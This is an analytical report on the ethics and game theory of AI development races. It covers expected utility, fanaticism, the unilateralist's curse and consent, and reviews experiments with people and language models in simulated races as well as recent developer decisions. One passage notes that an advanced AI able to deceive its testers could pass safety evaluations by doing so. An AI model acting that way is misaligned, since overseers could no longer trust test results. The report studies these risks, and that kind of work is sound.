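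This gap matters because a person violates continuity if they refuse any risk of extinction, however small, whatever the gain. A trader could charge this person a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. But the person gets some safety for each penny, so they never suffer a guaranteed loss.

A developer can therefore refuse on principle to gamble with humanity's survival without being vulnerable to a money pump. But the principle doesn't keep it out of a race. If its launch carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and a rival will otherwise launch with a 25 per cent risk, a developer that puts survival above everything should launch. Outside a race, the principle would forbid almost everything. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting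 a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

The consistency argument also does not settle what people should value. Someone who gives great weight to keeping promises or not killing can consistently refuse to race. They can also put an upper limit on utility, which is why Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, distinguishes expected utility from expected value. If value is the total number of happy lives, doubling the number of lives always doubles the value, but utility may rise by less with each added life and never pass some limit. The arguments for extreme acts need utility to have no limit, which consistency does not require.

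### Tiny chances of enormous value

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to use magical powers to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do this is one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

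Pascal may not be able to escape the problem by trusting bigger promises less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, explained that a very short description can specify an unimaginably large number, so the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, describes a version of Pascal's mugging that needs no magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save humanity. He says the £2 will pay the electricity bill of a brewery that also makes vaccines, and that its vaccine will stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. The descendant thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The stranger adds that every act slightly changes the risk of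 extinction, and asks whether the descendant is prepared to kill if the calculation supports it. Torres's warning that longtermism could be used to justify atrocities follows the same logic.

This logic is harder to reject because every alternative has a serious drawback, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. The next ticket gives 100 years and is again 0.1 per cent less likely to work, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is below one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

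Beckstead and Thomas call a person who accepts every swap reckless, and Wilkinson calls them fanatical. A person who refuses one of the swaps, however large the prize, is timid, because they give up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. That violates transitivity, and if the person actually prefers the first ticket, the devil could charge them to swap back to it and start again.

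Timidity also has strange implications, though it may seem the obvious choice. If value has a ceiling, the worth of a good deed depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might then be trivial because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Ignoring every outcome below some fixed probability is worse, since we can divide any outcome into versions that are each too unlikely to count.

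Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks these problems are worse. He thinks people recoil from it because they are bad at dealing with small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million. But these findings are also a reason not to be fanatical in practice. People who treat one in 100 like one in a million can hardly know whether an act lowers the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion or raises it by the same amount.

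### Is AI a case of this kind?

Users of the forum LessWrong disputed early on whether worries like these apply to AI. In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, a user called XiXiDu argued that puzzles such as Pascal's mugging expose faults in current theories of rationality. XiXiDu concluded that people should discount those theories when following them would mean extraordinary acts, and should set some limit, even an arbitrary one, on how far to follow them.

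One reader asked what XiXiDu would use instead, and argued that if a method is imperfect but better than intuition, its flaws are a reason to look for a better method, not to return to intuition. XiXiDu admitted having no answer. Another reader thought capping utility would be simpler than changing the rules of reasoning. Others replied that Pascal's mugging did not apply to AI, because the danger was not improbable. One of them put the chance that AI would destroy most of what people value at 20 per cent or more.

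XiXiDu accepted that the danger was likely, but objected to adding the value of colonising a distant supercluster to the calculation, because that could justify almost anything. XiXiDu also feared that people who thought disaster was close would do incredibly stupid things. A reader answered that forum members were mostly doing research or funding it. That was reassuring at the time, but people have since argued seriously for pivotal acts and for airstrikes on data centres.

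Both sides were partly right, because a catastrophe can be likely even if an act has only a tiny chance of preventing it. If a developer thinks its own launch carries a 20 per cent risk and its rival's 25 per cent, its choice changes the risk by five percentage points, far more than in Torres's example of an atrocity that lowers the risk by one in a million.

A ceiling on value separates the two cases. Suppose the whole future can be worth no more than 100 times the lives of the eight billion people alive today, or 800 billion lives. An act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves at most 800,000 lives in expectation, too few to justify killing a billion people. The five-point difference is still worth 40 billion lives. Rejecting fanaticism defeats the case for terrible acts with a minute chance of saving the future, but it barely weakens the ordinary argument for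 racing. The ceiling also doesn't rule out every atrocity, because killing a billion people would still have a positive expected value if it cut the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

A more cautious theory of choice isn't always safer either. According to *Respect for others risk attitudes and the long run future*, the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes, and Buchak argues that they should do so when choosing for others. Suppose the future has a 70 per cent chance of being very happy, worth 100, and a 30 per cent chance of being equally miserable, worth −100. Its expected utility is 40. A cautious person might square the chance of the better outcome, giving it a weight of 49 per cent and the worse one 51 per cent. With those weights, the future is worth −2, so extinction, at 0, ranks higher.

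Pettigrew (2022) develops this problem in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. Efforts to prevent extinction make both a long, happy future and a long, miserable one more likely. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew concludes that risk-sensitive theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction, and remains agnostic about whether to accept this or reject one of the argument's other assumptions. A developer that gave up expected utility out of caution could therefore adopt a theory with worse recommendations.

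### The most optimistic developer decides

The calculation so far assumes that the developer's estimates are correct. In practice they will often be wrong, and when several developers can each act alone, their mistakes do not cancel out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one. Thomas Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

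In the model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an act and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If each has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful act is good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value of launching an AI is −1, and developers' estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. A developer will think the launch worthwhile only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too high, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58 per cent. The table also shows what happens if every developer is biased in favour of launching, or if every developer demands a higher estimate.

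| | One developer | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimates correct on average** | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| **Estimates too high by 0.5 on average** | 31% | 52% | 84% | 98% |
| **No bias, but launch only if the estimate is above 1** | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21% |

Nobody in the first row is selfish, reckless or biased. The launch goes ahead because the most optimistic developer makes the decision for everyone.

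The same arithmetic applies to a joint pause, which any one developer can break. If the pause's true value is 1, each of five developers has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that the world would be better off without it. The chance that at least one breaks it is again 58 per cent.

A developer that understands the curse can correct for it. Before acting, it should ask how good the launch is likely to be, assuming its own estimate is the highest, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. In an example where good and bad acts are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold is 1. Voting also helps: if five developers launched only when a majority thought it worthwhile, the chance of the harmful launch would fall from 58 to 3 per cent.

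However, the right people would have to vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would have this flaw, since people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build do not usually found companies to build it. It would also exclude the billions of other people a launch would affect.

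Real developers fit the model imperfectly because they do not all want the same thing and their mistakes are not independent. They read the same research and run similar tests. If they all made exactly the same mistake, the chance of a harmful launch would stay at 16 per cent however many developers there were, but a vote could not catch the mistake either.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks who ignored everyone else have often done good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection to their view. For example, most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were so hostile to dissent that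 a push towards acting alone may have helped. Their reply seems stronger for AI than for leaks or new ideas, because a society can recover from a bad idea but might not recover from an AI disaster.

The curse shows how to calculate expected utility more carefully, but it does not refute the premise that one ought to maximise it. So an act that still looks best after the correction remains the one to choose. It is unclear whether many acts would survive the correction, particularly if the people making the estimates are biased.

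### Judging oneself and one's rivals

A developer considering a launch has to judge how safe its own system is, how safe its rival's is, and what the rival would do if it won. It has a stake in each answer. It has spent years and a great deal of money on its own system, knows its own good intentions, and sees its rival mostly from outside.

Even a well-meaning person can misjudge a rival, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and a bomb of unprecedented power. He first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project. Rotblat did not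 want money or glory from the bomb, but a company might want both, which would give it more reasons to make the same mistake.

Developers also decide for themselves how much doubt about safety is acceptable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it concluded in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that more research was needed. Häggström compares this with the first atomic test, which went ahead although the physicists who had checked whether it could ignite the atmosphere wrote that more work was highly desirable. Neither decision led to disaster, but both were made by the people running the project. Häggström adds that tests become less informative as AI improves, because a system that can deceive its testers may pass by doing so.

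Even an unbiased developer should not take a small estimated advantage in safety at face value. Suppose that two developers' systems typically differ in safety by about five percentage points, and that estimates of the difference are typically wrong by ten. If a developer estimates that its own system is five points safer, the standard statistical correction shrinks the advantage to one point. If the developer also tends to overestimate its advantage by five points, the corrected advantage is zero.

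This correction can change the decision. In the earlier example, with risks of 20 and 25 per cent, a developer that thought a safe launch by its rival would be as good as its own should pause unless the chance of the rival launching was above 67 per cent. If the rival's risk is really 21 per cent, that threshold rises to 91 per cent. The argument for launching first then holds only if the developer is almost certain that its rival will launch, which is the kind of judgement Rotblat got wrong.

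### Risking other people's lives

Even a perfect estimate might not give a developer the right to act on it. Häggström imagines a passenger in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release GPT-5 when the paper appeared in August 2025. In Altman's case, nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and he had not asked the people at risk, as the driver had. Altman could answer that AI offers far more than five minutes, and he would be right if it might cure ageing. But a larger benefit would only give people a better reason to agree, and he would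 still need to ask them.

One objection to acting on such a calculation is that people have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death without their consent. This right can't cover every risk, or nobody could drive a car. Drivers impose very small risks on one another, under public rules that most people accept, and nearly everyone benefits. A company that exposes everyone to a 10 per cent risk of death, under rules it wrote itself, can't justify the risk on any of these grounds.

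Giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, as Häggström also said in reply to Bostrom. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that if people have no veto, it is wrong to speak of informed consent, since individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, meaning elections in which the danger from AI is a central issue and voters understand it. This is a much weaker requirement than the consent a doctor needs from a patient, but a much stronger one than a company's own decision to launch.

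Unlike the taxi driver, a developer in a race can reply that a rival would otherwise impose a greater risk. Suppose a second driver is about to force the same passengers into another car and jump the bridge with a 25 per cent risk of killing them. The first driver could prevent this by jumping now with a 20 per cent risk, and the passengers might well want that. The driver should ask them if there is time, and otherwise can reasonably do what they would probably want, as doctors do with unconscious patients.

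The right to consent therefore defeats the argument for launching whenever a developer has time to ask governments and the public. In a race that lasts for years, there is nearly always time. In a real emergency, the right only weakens the argument. But a developer has a weak claim to this exception if it helped create the emergency by racing, or kept the danger secret until it was too late to ask.

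Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they will say that saving enough lives can justify violating any right. The forum post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that moderate deontologists also let very high stakes override the most serious moral constraints. Few people, for example, would let a city burn to avoid trespassing. However, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *Staking our future* rejects the general principle that constraints become insignificant when the stakes are high.

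The consequentialist's answer also goes further than a well-known argument for longtermism. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill hold that people should choose one of the best available acts when the stakes are high and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, they apply this only to acts that violate no serious moral constraint. Their argument supports giving money to safety research, but not killing anyone or risking everyone's lives.

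If high stakes can override a right, and the stakes include 10^30 possible future lives, the right would never protect anyone, as Torres warned. A moderate deontologist therefore has to require a substantial probability of saving the lives, as well as a large number of them. On that view, a government could not bomb a city for a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chances. A developer might still be allowed to launch if it had very good evidence that everyone would otherwise face a greater risk. An absolutist would forbid the launch even then, and would have to accept the greater risk.

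### One act or a policy

Someone who cares only about expected utility can still object to calculating it case by case. A developer also chooses, knowingly or not, a general policy for deciding when to launch, and the policy with the highest expected utility may rule out an act that looks best when considered alone.

Häggström gives the example of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. But if companies accepted a 2 per cent risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A company that considered only its next release would miss this cumulative risk.

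The same point is a reply to one defence of fanaticism. Wilkinson argues that maximising expected value is a good policy for the world as a whole, because many people make so many separate decisions that even long shots eventually succeed. This works for charities whose failures cost only money, but not for gambles with extinction on Earth, where the first failure would rule out any later success.

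A policy also affects what rivals do. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, each side values its own safe victory at 120. Hurrying alone is worth 108, waiting together 98, hurrying together 78 and waiting alone 48. A developer that decides case by case will always hurry, because hurrying is better whatever its rival does. But suppose the rival waits 90 per cent of the time for a developer known to keep its promises, and 10 per cent of the time for one known to recalculate at every opportunity. Keeping promises is then worth 93 on average (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 48), and recalculating is worth 81 (0.1 × 108 + 0.9 × 78).

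A developer can therefore do better, by its own standard, if it keeps its promises even when its latest calculation recommends breaking them, but only if rivals can tell that it is this kind of developer. If rivals wait equally often for both kinds, keeping promises is always worse. In this example, the trustworthy developer comes out ahead only if its rival waits for it more than 66 per cent of the time.

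Calculating the expected utility of policies can also take error into account. Consider the rule "launch first if your system is safer than your rival's". If two developers follow it and each thinks the other's system is more dangerous, both will launch, although one of them must be wrong. A rule that required an independent comparison would stop at least one of them. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar case for their norms against acting alone. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, could treat such a norm as a real moral principle.

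The standard objection is that keeping a rule is irrational in the one case where breaking it would do more good. If the rival has already agreed to wait, the developer gains 10 by breaking its promise. But a developer has poor evidence that it has found a true exception. Biased or unusually optimistic developers feel just as sure, so if confidence were enough to justify breaking the rule, they would break it most often. Also, a rival who expects the developer to break its promise at the decisive moment will not wait in the first place.

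This second answer grows weaker as the race nears its end, because a developer that has gained a decisive strategic advantage loses nothing by breaking its word unless it values keeping it. Rivals will therefore want more than a record of honesty from a time when honesty was also in the developer's interest. They need some reason to think it would still keep its word once nobody could punish it.

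## How people, AI models and companies behave in races

Predictions about AI races usually assume that developers maximise expected utility, whether or not they should. This assumption is hard to test because almost any choice can maximise expected utility under some combination of values and probabilities. A developer that launches a risky system, for example, may think the risk is small, the prize is enormous or its rival is wicked. Experimenters can narrow the possible explanations by paying participants money and telling them the odds.

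### People in a paid race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If both players chose unsafe development, each got 2 points, and if both chose safe, each got 1. If only one chose unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

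The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, but a player who lost the race faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. If the maximum was 60 per cent and the winner had been unsafe half the time, the risk was 30 per cent. Different groups played with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

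The expected points for players who never changed their minds were:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Always unsafe against always safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Always safe against always unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, players who want the most points should be unsafe. At 60 per cent, two careful players do much better than two careless ones, but a player can beat a careful rival by half a step by taking one unsafe step and then being careful. In a nine-round race, this carries a risk of only 7 per cent. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the only stable cautious one is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move, and it is stable only at 90 per cent.

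Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect how they raced. Each player first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but this choice did not predict how the player raced.

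Even the small drop from 64 per cent is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the three groups do not clearly differ.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. The size of this effect is uncertain, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for this by giving each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe choices, as they had planned before the experiment, the effect shrank by more than half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

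The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, players who were behind were more likely than leaders to choose unsafe development next, but this result is significant in only one version of the regression. When a player had just chosen unsafe development, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely than players who were behind to choose it again.

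Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind, but players could also produce it by simply calculating their payoffs. Only winners face a setback, so a player who expects to lose can be unsafe without risk and earn more in every round. Some of the unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 per cent may have been good strategy, because the best reply to a rival who is always unsafe is to be safe once and unsafe afterwards. The player then stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 points with no risk, compared with an expected 7 points from tying.

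The safe choices at 10 per cent are harder to explain as a way of earning points. More than a third of choices in that group were safe, although unsafe choices earned more points whether the rival always chose safe or always chose unsafe. The screen labelled the options SAFE and UNSAFE, and some people may have disliked picking UNSAFE.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people finely adjust their behaviour to the odds. It is much weaker evidence about how people behave in races that risk everyone's lives, because an unsafe player endangered nobody else and the prize was £2.

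### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, with the same payoffs, expected length of nine rounds and three levels of risk. Each model raced against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models.

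The next table compares five of the models with people and with a theoretical benchmark, a simulated population in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **People (from round two)** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
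| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly reacted. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, acting unsafely in nearly every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 per cent suggests that it was also careful when the risk was 60 per cent. If so, its copies made the choice that gave the pair the highest payoff at every risk level, though at 60 per cent the benchmark predicts a different choice for selfish players.

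GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues classified the races using eleven typical patterns of play. People showed all eleven, whereas more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two of the patterns. Like people, Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its rival's last move, but most of the other models did not.

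Changing the prompt could matter more than everything else. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models they tested this way.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The models in the table did not take this test, and a stronger model would probably do better. Their choices still show that AI models have no single way of racing, and that whoever writes the instructions can largely decide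 how reckless a model is.

### Advice and role-play

States and companies may ask AI for advice about a race long before they let it make the decisions. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks and asked 15 models what one of the parties should do. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits.

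Three of the games in the test resemble AI races: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. In chicken, each side does best by pressing ahead while the other gives way, but if both press ahead, the outcome is the worst for everyone. An AI race looks like chicken when a second racer adds a lot of danger. The table shows how often two copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

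| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 15 models** | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% | 54% |

An adviser that cared only about its client's payoff would never recommend restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but often might in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash comes close to this. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 do the reverse, showing more restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, where it lowers their client's payoff, than in the stag hunt, where it might raise it. They may be giving weight to the other side's welfare, which would explain their restraint in the prisoner's dilemma but not why they do worse in the stag hunt.

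The models gave different advice depending on how the question was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. When given only the numbers, without a story, the models defected in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A government that asked a model to calculate the expected utility of an arms race could get more aggressive advice than one that described the same situation in words. However, the scenarios cover many subjects besides AI races, and each involves a single decision with no chance to react.

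In the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies and react to one another over years of imagined progress. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games. They found that races tended to destabilise the imagined world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but had trouble making them last. The security of AI systems and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

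The people who drew these lessons also ran the games and wrote the rules about what AI could do. The games are useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's system, but they can't be used to estimate how often real leaders would make those moves.

### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Developers have at least once had to decide whether to accept a calculated risk of ending the world. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the oceans or the air. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) retells the story as a precedent for AI.

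Compton at first preferred Nazi slavery to any risk of igniting the atmosphere, but he later accepted a small one. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, whom Polborn quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, was sure there was no danger. Others were less certain, and on the way to the first test Enrico Fermi joked that it would take a miracle to ignite the atmosphere and that he put the chance of a miracle at ten per cent.

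The scientists and their superiors made this decision in secret, on behalf of about 2.3 billion people. At a risk of three in a million, the expected loss among people then alive was about 7,000 lives, which is small compared with the war's death toll. On the impersonal view, the same risk would have been far too high to take for an ordinary military advantage.

Polborn thinks the figure was "pure fantasy". A nuclear explosion either ignites the atmosphere or does not, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right theory, and they were sometimes wrong. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had thought one of its ingredients, lithium-7, was nearly inert. Polborn suggests that 1 per cent might have been a more realistic estimate, which would have made the expected loss 23 million lives, over three thousand times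 as many as Compton's limit allowed.

Germany faced the same question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty, and getting no final answer. Speer reported that Hitler was not pleased by the idea of the earth becoming "a glowing star", and that such worries contributed to the decision not to pursue a bomb. If that is right, even a ruler with a terrible record could see the risk of a shared catastrophe as a reason to stop. But this is one minister's later account, and Germany had other reasons to stop.

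Polborn uses this history to build a model in which every developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point it destroys everyone. The least careful developer determines whether they reach that point, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals makes its own technology weaker without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally careless, and the one that most wants to win sets the level.

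In one of Polborn's examples, winning is worth only a tenth as much to each developer as avoiding catastrophe. A lone developer would take no risk. With two developers, the risk depends on how much a small technological lead improves the odds of winning. In the best equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if technology that is 10 per cent stronger gives its owner 1.3 to 1 odds of winning, and 42 per cent if it gives 17 to 1 odds. Polborn concludes that competition could push even safety-conscious AI developers into extreme recklessness, and that they may need regulation or some other way to coordinate.

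Adding competitors makes the race safer in this model, unlike in most of the others. With five developers instead of two, the risks fall to 4 and 32 per cent. A developer with more rivals is less likely to win by relaxing safety slightly, but dying would be just as bad for it. A year later, Polborn and two colleagues modelled firms that share a fixed amount of resources and found that adding competitors made the race more dangerous. The number of racers is therefore a poor guide to danger unless we know what they are competing over.

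The development of the atomic bomb shows that capable people will accept a risk to everyone if they think the risk is small and the cause is important. It is weaker evidence that competition made them accept it, because the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered, when only the war with Japan remained.

### Leaders who state the risk and carry on

Compton said that the calculated risk was below the limit he had named, but some leaders of AI companies have named much larger risks and kept building. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. Some business leaders outside AI companies are worried too. In a survey at a Yale summit in 2023, which Polborn cites, 42 per cent of chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, although "could" may mean anything from a remote chance to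 a likely one.

Amodei explained why Anthropic continues to develop AI in the November 2026 essay quoted by KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

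These reasons resemble an expected-utility argument. "Infeasible" means that rivals would probably carry on, and someone who fears authoritarian states would place a low value on one of them winning, even safely. But "undesirable" suggests that Amodei would not want to stop even if everyone else did. In the earlier model of building and pausing, someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent would rather build than see everyone stop for good only if they thought a catastrophe would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. A person who counts all future generations could hardly believe that, but someone who hopes AI will cure ageing for people now alive might.

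Amodei's view that the risk is not fixed is a reasonable reply, but it makes his promise to stop difficult to check. Under Compton's rule, however badly he applied it, his colleagues knew which result would end the project. Amodei's company would stop if it lost confidence, and it would judge for itself whether it had.

Critics doubt that companies mean what they say about danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Clark had written that Anthropic was growing powerful systems "that we do not fully understand". According to Albergotti, the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought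 this made matters worse. In Shapira's view, a company that warns of the danger and builds AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

The leader of an AI company can be both sincere and self-interested. A leader who truly fears a rival's AI has reason to raise money, hire the best researchers and stay in front, and so does one who cares only about money. Outsiders therefore learn little about a leader's motives from seeing the company continue to build. They would learn more from seeing it hold back when that meant giving up money or its lead.

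### A company that slowed down

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

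Six weeks is a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Tan's argument, that a developer should go first if its rival is sure to, does not predict it. The delay is consistent with the 2013 race model, in which a leader that is some distance ahead can take more precautions. It is also consistent with Amodei's own view that caution attracts customers and recruits. If he is right, the delay may be less of a disadvantage than it seems.

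Anthropic's pause will probably not slow AI much. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Rivals can carry on, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues inside Anthropic. It also reports that Amodei has promised to extend the pause if security has not improved enough by January.

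Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The proposal concerns future systems and does not include a delay by OpenAI to match Anthropic's. OpenAI had shown restraint in September, however, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

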